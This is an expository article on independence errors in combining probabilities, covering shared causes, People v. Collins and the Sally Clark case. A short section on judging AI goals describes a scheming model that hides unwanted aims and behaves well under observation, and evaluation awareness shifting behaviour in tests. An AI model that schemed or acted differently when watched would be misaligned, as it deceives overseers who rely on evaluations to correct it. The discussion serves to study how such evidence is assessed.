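# Independence errors in forensic and diagnostic statistics, and what they teach about assessing AI goals

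## When probabilities may be multiplied

Someone makes an independence error by multiplying the probabilities of several facts as if the facts were unrelated, when they are not. If three facts each have a probability of one in ten, multiplying gives one in a thousand. Six such facts give one in a million, and few jurors or doctors know how to dispute a figure like that. Calculations like this helped to convict Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery in California in the 1960s and Sally Clark of murder in England a generation later (higher courts reversed both convictions). Physicians have used the same arithmetic to turn lists of symptoms into diagnoses. The problem has recently come up again in artificial intelligence research, where people try to judge a system's goals from its behaviour, its statements about itself and measurements of its inner workings, and need to know how strong this evidence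 is when combined.

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate under the right condition. The product rule states it: the probability that several events all occur is the product of their probabilities, if the events are independent. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that A and B are independent when learning about B leaves the probability of A unchanged. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Two cards drawn from a pack without replacement are not independent. The first card is an ace with probability 4/52, but if it is an ace, only three aces remain among the other 51 cards. The probability of drawing two aces is therefore 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221, whereas treating the draws as independent would give 4/52 × 4/52, or 1 in 169.

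The calculation for the aces follows the chain rule, which holds for any events whatever:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer lists. The product rule is the special case in which the conditions after "given" make no difference. Anyone who multiplies plain probabilities has thus put P(B) in the place of P(B given A), and owes a reason for the exchange. With the aces the exchange makes the combination look slightly too common. With traits that tend to go together, such as fair hair and blue eyes, it makes the combination look too rare. The chain rule avoids both errors, but it asks for data that hardly anyone has. For six traits, its last factor is the frequency of the sixth among people who already have the other five.

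### Related facts that become independent

Pieces of good evidence for the same hypothesis are related. Two sound tests for a disease, for instance, must agree more often than they would by chance, because both respond to the disease. Problems arise when something besides the disease also makes their results correlate. Conditional independence rules this out. It means that the results are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed, for example among healthy patients only.

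*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) gives an everyday example. Carol is at home with probability 0.2 before six in the evening and 0.6 after six. Her dog barks with probability 0.1 when she is home and 0.6 when she is away, whatever the hour. The hour and the barking are dependent overall, since the dog barks 50% of the time before six and 30% of the time afterwards, but they are independent once we know whether Carol is home.

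To use the two facts as evidence, an observer starts from a prior, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and arrives at a posterior, its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

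The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Carol is home 40% of the time, so the prior odds that she is home are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. Three quarters of her hours at home fall after six, compared with one third of her hours away, so the likelihood ratio for the late hour is 2.25. The dog is silent 90% of the time when she is home and 40% of the time when she is away, so the likelihood ratio for silence is also 2.25. If it is after six and the dog is silent, the posterior odds are 2.25 × 2.25 × 2/3, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability that Carol is home is about 77%.

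The multiplication of the two ratios in that last step needs conditional independence, and needs it twice over, once with Carol home and once with Carol away. Without it only the chain rule remains. For two results, E1 and E2, the combined ratio is always the ratio for E1 multiplied by

P(E2 given E1, hypothesis true) / P(E2 given E1, hypothesis false).

This second factor measures what E2 adds once E1 is known, and it can differ greatly from the ratio for E2 alone.

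The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one example in which the pieces of evidence are assumed to be independent and one in which they are not. In the first, a hair match with a likelihood ratio of 40 and a DNA match with a likelihood ratio of 200 raise prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to 8 to 1, assuming that hair colour and genetic profile are independent. Even that assumption is questionable, since ancestry affects both. In the second, two security cameras cover the same spot from a similar angle. If the first records a passer-by who merely resembles the defendant, the second will very likely record the same passer-by, so given the first recording, the likelihood ratio for the second is close to 1. Multiplying by the ratio the second recording would have on its own is double counting, because it treats overlapping pieces of evidence as if each were wholly new.

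Double counting evidence can make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker, such as a physician, who receives a recommendation from an AI system that has drawn on some of the same test results. Extra information never hurts someone who combines the recommendation with their own information correctly. But the physician in the model treats the two as independent, and with moderate overlap, a weak but informative system then makes the decisions worse. With heavy overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, however capable the AI is. This is a theorem about a model, not an observation of physicians, though Amin and colleagues base the assumed behaviour on experiments in which people neglected correlation in this way.

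Dependence can also strengthen evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives a DNA example about whether a sample is of Samoan origin. Multiplying the ratios for the separate genetic markers gives 163, while the exact calculation gives 302. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes two independent witnesses who tell the same very unusual story. Either story alone would suggest a lie, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same one separately, so the testimonies may be stronger evidence together than apart. Multiplication overstates the evidence for a hypothesis if the results are correlated mainly when the hypothesis is false, and understates it if they are correlated mainly when the hypothesis is true.

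### Rarity and strength

People multiply for two purposes that are easy to confuse. To compute how rare a combination of traits is (for example, what share of couples or DNA profiles has all of them), they multiply the traits' frequencies in a population, and the traits must be independent within that population. To compute how strongly several results favour a hypothesis, they multiply likelihood ratios, and the results must be conditionally independent under each of the hypotheses being compared.

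A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, and a rarity figure gives only the second probability. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the forensic literature, a prosecutor in a child abuse case points out that only 3% of children who have not been abused rock back and forth. If 3% of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. A frequency of one in a thousand gives a ratio of a thousand only if the result is practically certain when the hypothesis is true, as it more or less is when a reliable test is run on the right person's DNA. A correctly calculated rarity can therefore still mislead about the strength of the evidence, and an error in the rarity carries over into any ratio calculated from it.

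### A shared cause and the limit it sets

A worked example shows how large the error can be. Three tests for a disease each detect 80% of cases and give a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. Each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and multiplying the ratios for three positives gives 512. If 1% of the population has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior probability is about 84%. In a population of 10,000, about 51 of the 100 sick people and about 10 of the 9,900 healthy ones would test positive three times.

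Now suppose that all three tests use the same blood sample, and that in 5% of healthy people some harmless substance in the blood sets off all three at once. This is a shared cause: something other than the hypothesis that makes several pieces of evidence come out the same way together. Let each test still have false alarms of 10% in total. The remaining healthy people must then produce false alarms at a rate of 0.05/0.95, about 5.3% per test, independently of one another. The probability that a healthy person tests positive three times is

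0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

where independence would have made it 0.001. If the tests still miss cases independently among the sick, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.0501, or about 10, and the posterior is about 9%. The same 51 sick people now stand among nearly 500 healthy ones.

Each test taken separately has the same accuracy figures, 80% and 10%, in both versions of the story. Only a record of all three tests on the same healthy people could reveal the difference, with fifty triple false alarms in a thousand people instead of the one that independence predicts. Salinas and Stanford recommend this sort of check, which compares the probabilities predicted by independence with the observed frequencies. It needs a reference standard, a method accepted as showing the truth, to establish who is really ill. In their simulations of repeated tests, the discrepancy grew with the number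 of repetitions and the correlation between them. Another of their simulations, with eight correlated markers of biological age, produced only a modest distortion, so a failure of independence does not always cause a large error.

More tests of the same kind do not help in the blood-sample case. The table assumes that every test is positive and that the shared cause can make them all positive.

| Positive tests | Ratio by multiplication | Actual ratio | Posterior by multiplication | Actual posterior |
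|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 64 | 12 | 39% | 11% |
| 3 | 512 | 10 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 6.6 | 99.7% | 6% |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 2.1 | over 99.99% | 2% |

The ratio cannot exceed 20, however many tests of this kind a laboratory adds and however well they detect true cases. Among sick people, the probability of an unbroken run of positives is at most 1. Among healthy people it is at least 0.05, because the shared cause alone produces such a run that often, and 1/0.05 is 20. From a prior of 1%, a ratio of 20 gives a posterior of about 17%. In the table the ratio falls after the second test, because ten imperfect tests will usually miss a sick person at least once, so ten straight positives start to suggest the substance in the blood instead.

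Two other results would be stronger evidence than a fourth agreeing test on the same sample. A positive result on a fourth test that the substance cannot affect, with the same ratio of 8, would bring the combined ratio to about 82 and the posterior to 45%. Surprisingly, two positives and one negative on the original three tests would give a ratio of about 51, five times that of three positives, because the negative rules out a cause that always sets off all three.

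Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. Using figures from an earlier experiment, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses, never reaches 95%, and falls with every further witness who agrees. The 1% is an assumption, which they suspect is too low. They see the same reasoning behind an old rule of Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to condemn him.

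Their example from cryptography is cleaner, because there the independence of the single tests is not in doubt. A standard test for prime numbers lets a non-prime through with probability of at most 1/4 per round, so that k rounds should let it through with probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray memory error in the computer may make the program accept every number it receives. If p is the probability of such a fault, the chance of a false acceptance is

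4⁻ᵏ × (1 − p) + p,

which never drops below p. After a month in memory Gunn and colleagues put p at about 2.6 in ten trillion. That is tiny, and still more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that the designers of such systems aim for. Beyond a certain number of rounds, further testing improves a term that no longer matters.

The error can sometimes be corrected by including the shared cause in the calculation. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) does this when DNA markers depend on an unknown relationship between the people in a case. It multiplies the markers' probabilities separately for each possible relationship, where multiplication is valid, and then averages the products, weighted by the probability of each relationship. The blood-sample calculation above has the same form, with the presence or absence of the substance in place of the relationship.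 The method works only if someone has thought of the shared cause and has some idea of how common it is.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, argues that ten weak, independent pieces of evidence are better than one very strong piece, even when the ten likelihood ratios multiply to the same total. A small doubt about whether a witness is lying can greatly weaken the strong piece but barely affects the weak ones. This advice is sound as long as the doubts are separate, because a single doubt that applies to all ten pieces limits their combined strength.

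### Evidence about the goals of AI systems

An AI goal is an outcome that a system organises its behaviour to bring about across situations. A chess program has the goal of winning, since its moves tend towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. Goals are much harder to identify in a large language model, a system that produces text and increasingly also acts on computers. Researchers draw on three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what the model does in tests or ordinary use. Self-report evidence is its statements about itself. Internal evidence is what researchers measure in its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, is partly behaviour and partly self-report, so an assessor who lists it as both counts the same evidence twice.

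Each kind of evidence could in principle have a likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that a model has a certain goal. But multiplying the ratios may not be valid, because all three kinds come from one network with one training history, and often from the same test session. For example, a scheming model hides aims that its developers would reject so that it can pursue them later. If such a model behaves well under observation, it would presumably also describe its aims as harmless, so the description adds little to the good behaviour as evidence against scheming. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also shift behaviour and self-report in the same direction, even if the model has no hidden aim.

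## The six multiplied traits in People v. Collins

In November 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor multiplied the frequencies of six traits to persuade a jury that Malcolm and Janet Collins had committed a robbery. Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, recounts the evidence in the opinion he wrote for the California Supreme Court, which reversed Malcolm's conviction. (Janet did not appeal.)

At about 11:30 a.m. on 18 June 1964, Juanita Brooks was pulling her groceries home along an alley in the San Pedro district when someone pushed her to the ground. She looked up and saw a young woman with blond hair running away. Her purse, which held $35 to $40, was gone. John Bass, who was at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blond ponytail run out and get into a yellow car. The car passed within six feet of him, and he saw that the driver was a black man with a beard and moustache.

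Janet Collins was white and wore a blond ponytail. Malcolm was black, and the couple had a yellow Lincoln with an off-white top. But Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver. Bass identified Malcolm in court but admitted he had been unsure at a police line-up soon after the robbery, where Malcolm appeared without a beard. Malcolm said he had shaved it off on 2 June, though other testimony indicated that he had a beard on 19 June. Both eyewitnesses remembered the woman wearing dark clothes, but the defence produced evidence that Janet had worn light ones.

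Other evidence looked worse for the couple. Janet worked as a housemaid in San Pedro, and her employer testified that Malcolm had picked her up at about 11:30, but the couple had told the police it was one o'clock. The day after the robbery Malcolm paid $35 in traffic fines, although he had not worked since their wedding on 2 June and Janet earned at most $12 a week. When the police came to arrest them, he ran out of the back door and hid in a neighbour's closet.

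To strengthen the identifications, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college, who explained the product rule with dice. Asked how common yellow cars were, the instructor said he could not assign a probability. The prosecutor therefore supplied the figures himself. Fairley and Mosteller (1974), in *A Conversation About Collins*, a dialogue between an imaginary lawyer and an imaginary statistician, reproduce his list:

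| Trait | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1/1000 |

The probabilities of the six traits multiply to 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jury that his figures were conservative and that the true chance of anyone else fitting so well was "something like one in a billion". The jurors convicted after five ballots.

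### Invented figures and overlapping traits

The Supreme Court found no evidence for any of the six figures. Sullivan doubted that anyone could ever supply such evidence, because the relevant population is the people and cars that might have been near the alley that morning, and no statistician can list them afterwards.

Accurate frequencies would not have justified the multiplication either. The instructor himself had said that the traits must be independent, and the prosecutor offered no proof that they were. Sullivan's example is the beard and the moustache, which Malcolm wore together in a photograph in evidence. By the chain rule, once the beard is on the list, the factor for the moustache should be the proportion of bearded men who have one. If they all do, the factor is 1 instead of 1/4, and the product becomes

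1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1000 = 1/3,000,000.

If only three bearded men in four have moustaches, it becomes 1 in 4 million.

TIME's *Decisions*, a magazine report on the ruling, pointed out a different overlap, that the bearded black man may already be counted as half of the interracial couple. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971), a law review article on probability in the courtroom, likewise notes that the factor for interracial couples largely restates the other traits. If the man is black and the woman is a white blonde, the couple must be interracial. Removing the 1/1000 factor for interracial couples would leave a probability of 1 in 12,000, and removing the moustache factor as well would leave 1 in 3,000.

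That correction goes too far, however, because people do not choose partners without regard to race. If the traits were independent, the prosecutor's figures would imply that 1 in 30 couples (1/10 × 1/3) consisted of a bearded black man and a blonde woman, yet he assumed that only 1 couple in 1,000 was interracial. Multiplying the man's traits by the woman's makes the combination look far too common, and multiplying again by 1/1000 errs in the other direction. The six figures alone are not enough to determine how nearly the two errors cancel.

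Fairley and Mosteller offer a reading under which the multiplication might be valid. The prosecutor could have meant the list as a chain of conditional frequencies, read from the bottom up. One couple in 1,000 is interracial, one in ten of those includes a bearded black man, one in three of those that remain includes a blonde, and so on. Multiplying the figures is then an application of the chain rule, which doesn't require independence. The figure of 1/10 for bearded black men supports this reading, because it is much too high for the whole population (they suggest about 1/50) but plausible among interracial couples. They also cite Charles Kingston, who removed the overlaps from the list, made explicit assumptions about dependence and got a result close to 1 in 12 million.

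They do not claim that the prosecutor had this in mind. The instructor had taught the jury the rule for independent events, and the moustache figure does not fit a chain of conditional frequencies, since far more than 1/4 of bearded men have moustaches. On this reading, the final figure could have been roughly right, but someone would still have had to measure the conditional frequencies.

The prosecutor also chose the traits with the defendants in front of him, and his list leaves out the dark clothing, on which the defence had evidence of a mismatch. Fairley and Mosteller quote the legal writer Cullison's remark that the list described the defendants better than it described what anyone had established about the robbers. Tribe calls this a selection effect and gives a more extreme case, *State v. Coolidge*, which reached the New Hampshire Supreme Court in 1969. An expert compared 40 particles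 from a victim's clothing with particles from the defendant's car and clothes, and found 27 matches. He put the chance of a single match at 1/10 and multiplied 27 such factors together, ignoring the 13 particles that did not match. The chance of at least 27 matches in 40 attempts is billions of times greater than his figure, and he had picked the 40 particles for their similarity. The court let the testimony stand.

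### From a rare description to a guilty couple

The 1 in 12 million figure also depended on the description of the robbers being accurate. Sullivan points out that the driver might have worn a false beard, the woman might have been a light-skinned black woman with bleached hair, or the witnesses might have been unreliable. Jurors normally weigh such risks, but the calculation left them out because nobody can quantify them, and Sullivan feared that few jurors would remember to consider them. The danger was greater here because nearly the whole description came from one man, Bass. Brooks saw blond hair but could not say whether the woman had a ponytail, and only Bass saw the car and its driver. If he was mistaken or had persuaded himself of what he saw, several of the six matches would lose their value together.

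Even if the description was perfect, the prosecutor was wrong to infer that this couple was almost certainly guilty because few couples matched it. This error is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In an appendix to its opinion, the court accepted the 1 in 12 million figure and considered how likely it was that a second couple fit the description. Let p be 1/12,000,000 and N the number of couples who might have been at the scene.

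- The probability that no couple fits is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one fits is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
- A particular couple is the only one to fit with probability p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Any of the N couples could be that one, so the probability that exactly one fits is N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹.
- Subtracting this from the probability of at least one gives the probability of two or more.
- The witnesses saw one such couple, so the court divides by the probability of at least one.

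If N is 12 million, the probability that no couple fits is about 0.368, and the probability that exactly one fits is about the same. The probability that at least one couple fits is 0.632, and the probability that two or more fit is 0.264. Dividing 0.264 by 0.632 gives the probability that two or more couples fit, given that at least one does. The result is 0.418, which the opinion reports as about 41%.

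This answer also relies on assumptions, and the choice of N matters most. Sullivan concedes that N "is not determinable", says that it exceeds several million and then claims that the result soon passes 40%, but that requires an N above about 11 million. Fairley and Mosteller point out that a probability of 1 in 12 million does not imply a population of 12 million couples. They compare this to tossing a coin ten times, where any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024 no matter how many sets of tosses are made. With 250,000 couples, the chance of a second match falls to about 1%.

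The court also relied on the product rule, because raising 1 − p to the power N treats the couples as independent. Twelve million separate couples would be 24 million people, more than lived in California. Sullivan allows for large values of N by noting that one person can belong to several possible couples, but couples who share a member are not independent.

Finally, the appendix assumes only that at least one couple in the population fits the description, but the evidence showed more specifically that the robbers fitted it. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2012) analyses a general version of the case, known as the island problem. One member of a population is the culprit and has a certain trait, and each of the N other members has it independently with probability p. On average, Np of the others have the trait, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 12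 million couples and a p of 1 in 12 million, that chance is 63%, so on this point the court's 41% was too low, which favoured the prosecution.

The island problem also gives the probability that the matching couple was guilty, which is what the jury had to judge. If every couple is equally likely to be guilty beforehand, and a couple tested at random matches, the probability of guilt is 1/(1 + Np). The table below applies this formula and the court's to several populations, with and without the factor for the moustache.

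| Couples | Second couple, 1 in 12 million | Guilt, 1 in 12 million | Second couple, 1 in 3 million | Guilt, 1 in 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1% | 98% | 4% | 92% |
| 3 million | 12% | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| 6 million | 23% | 67% | 69% | 33% |
| 12 million | 42% | 50% | 93% | 20% |
| 24 million | 69% | 33% | 99.7% | 11% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Bayes' theorem, with a prior of 1 in 6 million, to get the 67% chance of guilt. For a population of 24 million couples, Tribe expects two to match, so he puts the chance that a matching couple is innocent at about one half. That would be right if exactly two couples were known to match. If two is only the average number expected to match by chance, the guilty couple must be added to it, and the chance of innocence is two thirds.

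The probability of guilt also depends on how the police found the suspects. If they test one couple at random and it matches, the match suggests that matching couples may be common. If they instead keep looking until they find a match, finding one is weaker evidence of that. For a population of 12 million couples, Slooten and Meester's formula for such a search gives a probability of guilt of 63%, up from 50%. The search formula is probably closer to what happened, because the Collinses came to trial for fitting the description, but it assumes that the police pick couples at random from a whole city, which no police force does.

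### What a better-prepared prosecutor could have done

Fairley and Mosteller think the court was too quick to suggest that when one rare thing has been seen, another like it probably exists. They also think the prosecutor could have collected data by asking the Registrar of Motor Vehicles how many cars were yellow and sending someone to count perhaps 1,000 cars near the alley at the same time of day as the robbery. Such a count would probably include no couple with all six traits, but it would show how often pairs and triples of traits occur together, which the product rule leaves out. It would also give a rough value for N, the number of couples passing through San Pedro around the time of the robbery.

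In one hypothetical example, a survey puts the frequency of couples matching the description between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With 250,000 couples in the area, the island formula gives a probability of guilt between 4% and 29% from the description alone. At a frequency of 1 in 25,000, Fairley and Mosteller calculate odds of about 2,200 to 1 that a second couple fits.

Tribe would have preferred the court to go further. Sullivan did not object to mathematics in court in general, but Tribe concludes that its usefulness at trial has been greatly exaggerated and that it conflicts with other values a trial should protect. Crump (2024), in *The New People v. Collins*, argues nearly the reverse. He defends the result but says that the reasoning was wrong by present standards and that the court described the prosecutor's evidence and argument one-sidedly. He thinks a court today should weigh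 the value of probabilistic reasoning against its tendency to mislead, as under Rule 403 of the rules of evidence. He also objects that the court faulted the mathematics for not proving guilt by itself, since no single piece of evidence has to do that.

Crump's last point is a fair criticism of the appendix, which leaves out the fines, the flight and the conflicting times. If a survey had put the odds of guilt from the description at 1 to 2.5, other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25 would have raised them to 10 to 1. But the prosecutor had no survey, and the other evidence would have needed the same care as the six traits. For example, Malcolm had a criminal record, which might have made him run from the police even if he was innocent.

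## The squared death rate in the Sally Clark case

Sally Clark, a solicitor from Cheshire, had lost two baby sons. In 1999 a paediatrician told an English jury that the chance of two such deaths from natural causes was 1 in 73 million, a figure obtained by squaring the estimated chance of one such death.

The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) gives the history. Sally Clark's first son, Christopher, died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, while his father was at an office party. The pathologist, Alan Williams, noted small bruises and a tear inside the upper lip, thought attempts at resuscitation might explain them, and gave the cause of death as a lung infection. The second son, Harry, died in January 1998, aged 8 weeks, and Williams concluded that someone had shaken him. Williams then re-examined the slides he had kept from Christopher's lungs and decided that Christopher's death had also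 been unnatural, with signs of smothering. In November 1999 a jury at Chester convicted Clark of both murders by ten votes to two.

Most of the trial was about medicine. The experts disagreed on nearly every finding, and even two of the prosecution's own witnesses would have recorded the cause of each death as unascertained. But Sir Roy Meadow, an emeritus professor of paediatrics, gave the jury precise figures for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, the term for sudden infant deaths that remain unexplained after a full investigation. He agreed that the risk of SIDS in a family like the Clarks was 1 in 8,543. For two deaths, he said, "you have to multiply 1 in 8,543 times 1 in 8,543", which gives about 1 in 73 million. With 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, two such deaths in one family would happen about once a century. He compared the odds to those of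 backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years running.

The Grand National comparison assumes that the two brothers' deaths were independent, which was the point in doubt. One year's winner has no bearing on the next year's, but brothers share parents, a home and many of their genes, so a factor that contributed to one death could also have contributed to the other.

### Where 1 in 8,543 came from

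*Sally Clark Appeal*, a statement Dawid wrote as a statistical expert for the defence, traces the figure to a government-funded study known as CESDI. Between 1993 and 1996, its researchers compared each of 325 cot deaths in five English regions with four living babies. Three traits predicted the deaths best: a smoker in the household, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. The Clarks had none of these traits, and the study put the rate for such families at 0.117 deaths per 1,000 births, or 1 in 8,543.

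That rate rests on few deaths. Dawid did not have the counts, so he supposed for illustration that there were four. The true rate could then easily be three times higher and its square nine times higher, about 1 in 8 million. Four was probably too low. *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* (Campbell, Hall and colleagues, 2008) used estimates of how common the traits were, and these imply about 17 deaths. Even with 17, the rate could be off by about half in either direction.

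The choice of traits is a separate fault, which would remain even if cot deaths in a family were independent. The CESDI researchers searched their data for the traits that best distinguished the babies who died from those who lived, then used the same data to estimate how rare cot death is in families without those traits. Some of the difference in risk between families with and without the traits will have been due to chance. A second study might pick other traits, and it would probably find a higher rate of cot death in families without the original three than the first study did. Dawid thought the uncertainty from choosing traits this way might be larger than the uncertainty from small numbers.

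Joyce (2002), in the mathematics magazine article *Beyond reasonable doubt*, points out that the prosecution also counted the traits that made cot death less likely for the Clarks and left out one that made it more likely. Both babies were boys, and nearly two thirds of cot deaths are of boys. In *People v. Collins* the prosecutor had drawn up his list of traits to fit the defendants. In the Clark case the list already existed, but someone still chose which of the family's traits to count.

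The CESDI report included the squared figure with a warning that it did not account for other factors that run in families. The jury saw the table without the accompanying text. But Professor Berry, one of the report's editors, testified for the defence and told the jury that simply squaring the rate was an illegitimate oversimplification.

### What the statisticians objected to

In October 2001, after Clark had lost her first appeal, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) published a statement calling the calculation invalid. Squaring would be right only if cot deaths arose independently within families. Nobody had given the court evidence that they did, and unknown genetic or environmental factors could well make a second death much more likely. The society also rejected 1 in 73 million even as a rough estimate, because the error was probably large and worked against the defendant.

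The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) repeated this three months later and added two points. The first was that the same data had been used both to choose the traits and to estimate the risk. The second was that Meadow's claim that a double cot death would happen about once a century applied to all births in the country a risk that held only for families without the three traits.

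### How a first death changes the risk of a second

Campbell and colleagues later calculated how much of the dependence comes from the three known traits alone. They assumed that cot deaths are independent within each group of families with the same number of risk factors. For each group, they multiplied the number of first deaths by the group's risk to get the number of second deaths, as Meadow had done. The table shows the result for 100 million births, with the first deaths rounded.

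| Risk factors | Risk of cot death | Share of births | First deaths | Second deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,543 | 33.9% | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| One | 1 in 1,616 | 47.9% | 30,000 | 18 |
| Two | 1 in 596 | 16.5% | 28,000 | 47 |
| Three | 1 in 214 | 1.7% | 8,000 | 37 |

Across all families, the risk of a first death is 0.69 per 1,000. Among families that have already lost a baby, the risk for the next child is 1.47 per 1,000, more than twice as high. The risk is higher because families with several risk factors are heavily over-represented among bereaved families, not because the first death raised any family's risk. Families with all three risk factors account for 1.7% of births, about 11% of first deaths and over a third of second deaths.

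The same thing happens whenever risk varies between families. Let r be a family's own risk. If deaths are independent once r is fixed, the probability of two deaths in a randomly chosen family is the average of r², and the risk after one death is

average of r² / average of r = average of r + (variance of r / average of r).

The last term is zero only if every family has the same risk. Otherwise squaring the average gives too small an answer, and the error grows as families' risks differ more. By Meadow's way of counting births, the 102 second deaths in the table would mean a double cot death in Britain about every 17 months, not once a century. Joyce reports that a charity for bereaved parents heard of one or two such cases a year.

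None of this helps Clark directly, because her family belongs in the first row, where the model leaves the risk of a second death at 1 in 8,543 and the chance of two at 1 in 73 million. Squaring the risk is wrong for such families only if they also differ among themselves in ways that the three traits do not capture. Suppose that 1% of them carry an inherited weakness that accounts for 30% of their cot deaths. The average risk is still 1 in 8,543, so nobody could detect the weakness from the rate of single deaths. But after one death there is a 30% chance that the family carries it, and the risk for the next baby rises to about 1 in 900. The chance of two deaths becomes about 1 in 7.7 million.

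Such weaknesses exist. *Cannings, R v* (2004), the judgment in which the Court of Appeal explained why it had freed another bereaved mother, Angela Cannings, quotes a study that found two families in which both babies had died of the same inherited condition. The condition was a metabolic disorder in one family and a heart rhythm disorder in the other. The birth of a third affected child helped doctors to make or confirm the diagnosis. The researchers wrote that all these deaths would have been unexplained a few years earlier.

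Campbell and colleagues tested their model on families in the Care of Next Infant programme (CONI), which supports parents after a cot death and had supported the Clarks with Harry. There were 18 second cot deaths among 6,373 cases, and the model predicted 14, with a 95% interval of 7 to 21. But the published CONI study did not report the families' individual risk factors, so they had to assume how common these were, and the prediction of 14 assumes they were much more common than in the CESDI study. With the CESDI figures, they report a prediction of only 5, with an interval of 2 to 11 (their own rate of 1.47 per 1,000 would give about 9). The observed 18 is well above both. They take the low prediction as a sign of unidentified risk factors, and say that nobody can tell how much higher the risk is for a particular family.

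Others have tried to measure the increase directly. Ray Hill, a mathematician who campaigned for Clark, put the risk for a second sibling at five to ten times the usual one, according to the Folbigg Inquiry's *Counsel assisting Part 2 Chapter 6*, a document from an Australian inquiry. Joyce had earlier reported a range of 10 to 22 from him. Bacon, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *How common is repeat sudden infant death syndrome?*, reviewed eight studies with estimates from 1.7 to 10.1 and found that every one failed their criteria for identifying cases, investigating deaths and matching controls. They thought the flaws mostly exaggerated the risk, which Patient Care's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* gives as probably below 1 in 500. (Three of the reviewers also worked on Campbell's model, so the two papers are not separate opinions.)

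Later data support an increased risk after a first death. Garstang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy*, followed 6,608 babies in the CONI programme between 2000 and 2015. They found 3.93 sudden unexpected deaths per 1,000 and called this ten times the national rate. But their figure includes deaths that investigators later explained, which the national rate of 0.31 excludes. Unexplained deaths alone came to 2.27 per 1,000, five to seven times the national rates they cite for 2006 and 2016. That is within Hill's range, though some of the increase must come from known risks such as smoking. The study is good evidence against independence across the population, but weaker evidence about a family like the Clarks.

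### Two cot deaths or two murders

Even a correct probability of two cot deaths would have been little use to the jury by itself. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the Clark babies had died naturally. This is another case of the prosecutor's fallacy, in which the rarity of an event is mistaken for the probability of innocence. Dawid (2004), in *Statistics and the Law*, considered this fallacy far more important than the squaring. Two infant deaths in one family are very rare whatever the cause, so the same reasoning would rule out murder as well as natural death.

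The jury knew that both babies had died and needed to compare the possible explanations. Dawid did this by squaring the murder rate, as Meadow had squared the cot death rate. In 1996, 14 of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales were murdered in their first year, which gives a probability of about 1 in 2 billion for two murders. Meadow's figure for two cot deaths was 1 in 73 million, which is 27 times more likely. On these figures, the probability of guilt before any medical evidence is about 3.5%. Dawid called this calculation at least as spurious as Meadow's and offered it only as an illustration.

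At the first appeal, in 2000, the judges declined to hear him in person. One of them said, "It's hardly rocket science." They agreed that the 1 in 73 million figure didn't help determine whether the deaths were natural, but upheld the convictions because they found the rest of the case overwhelming.

The philosopher Sesardic (2007) argues in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* that the statisticians made worse mistakes than Meadow. He says that independence is a question for paediatricians, and he quotes several who believed that cot death does not run in families. Bereaved parents might also take extra care with the next baby, which would lower the risk. Even if a first death quadruples the risk of a second, the chance of two is still only 1 in 18 million, and he doubts that this is much less incriminating than Meadow's figure.

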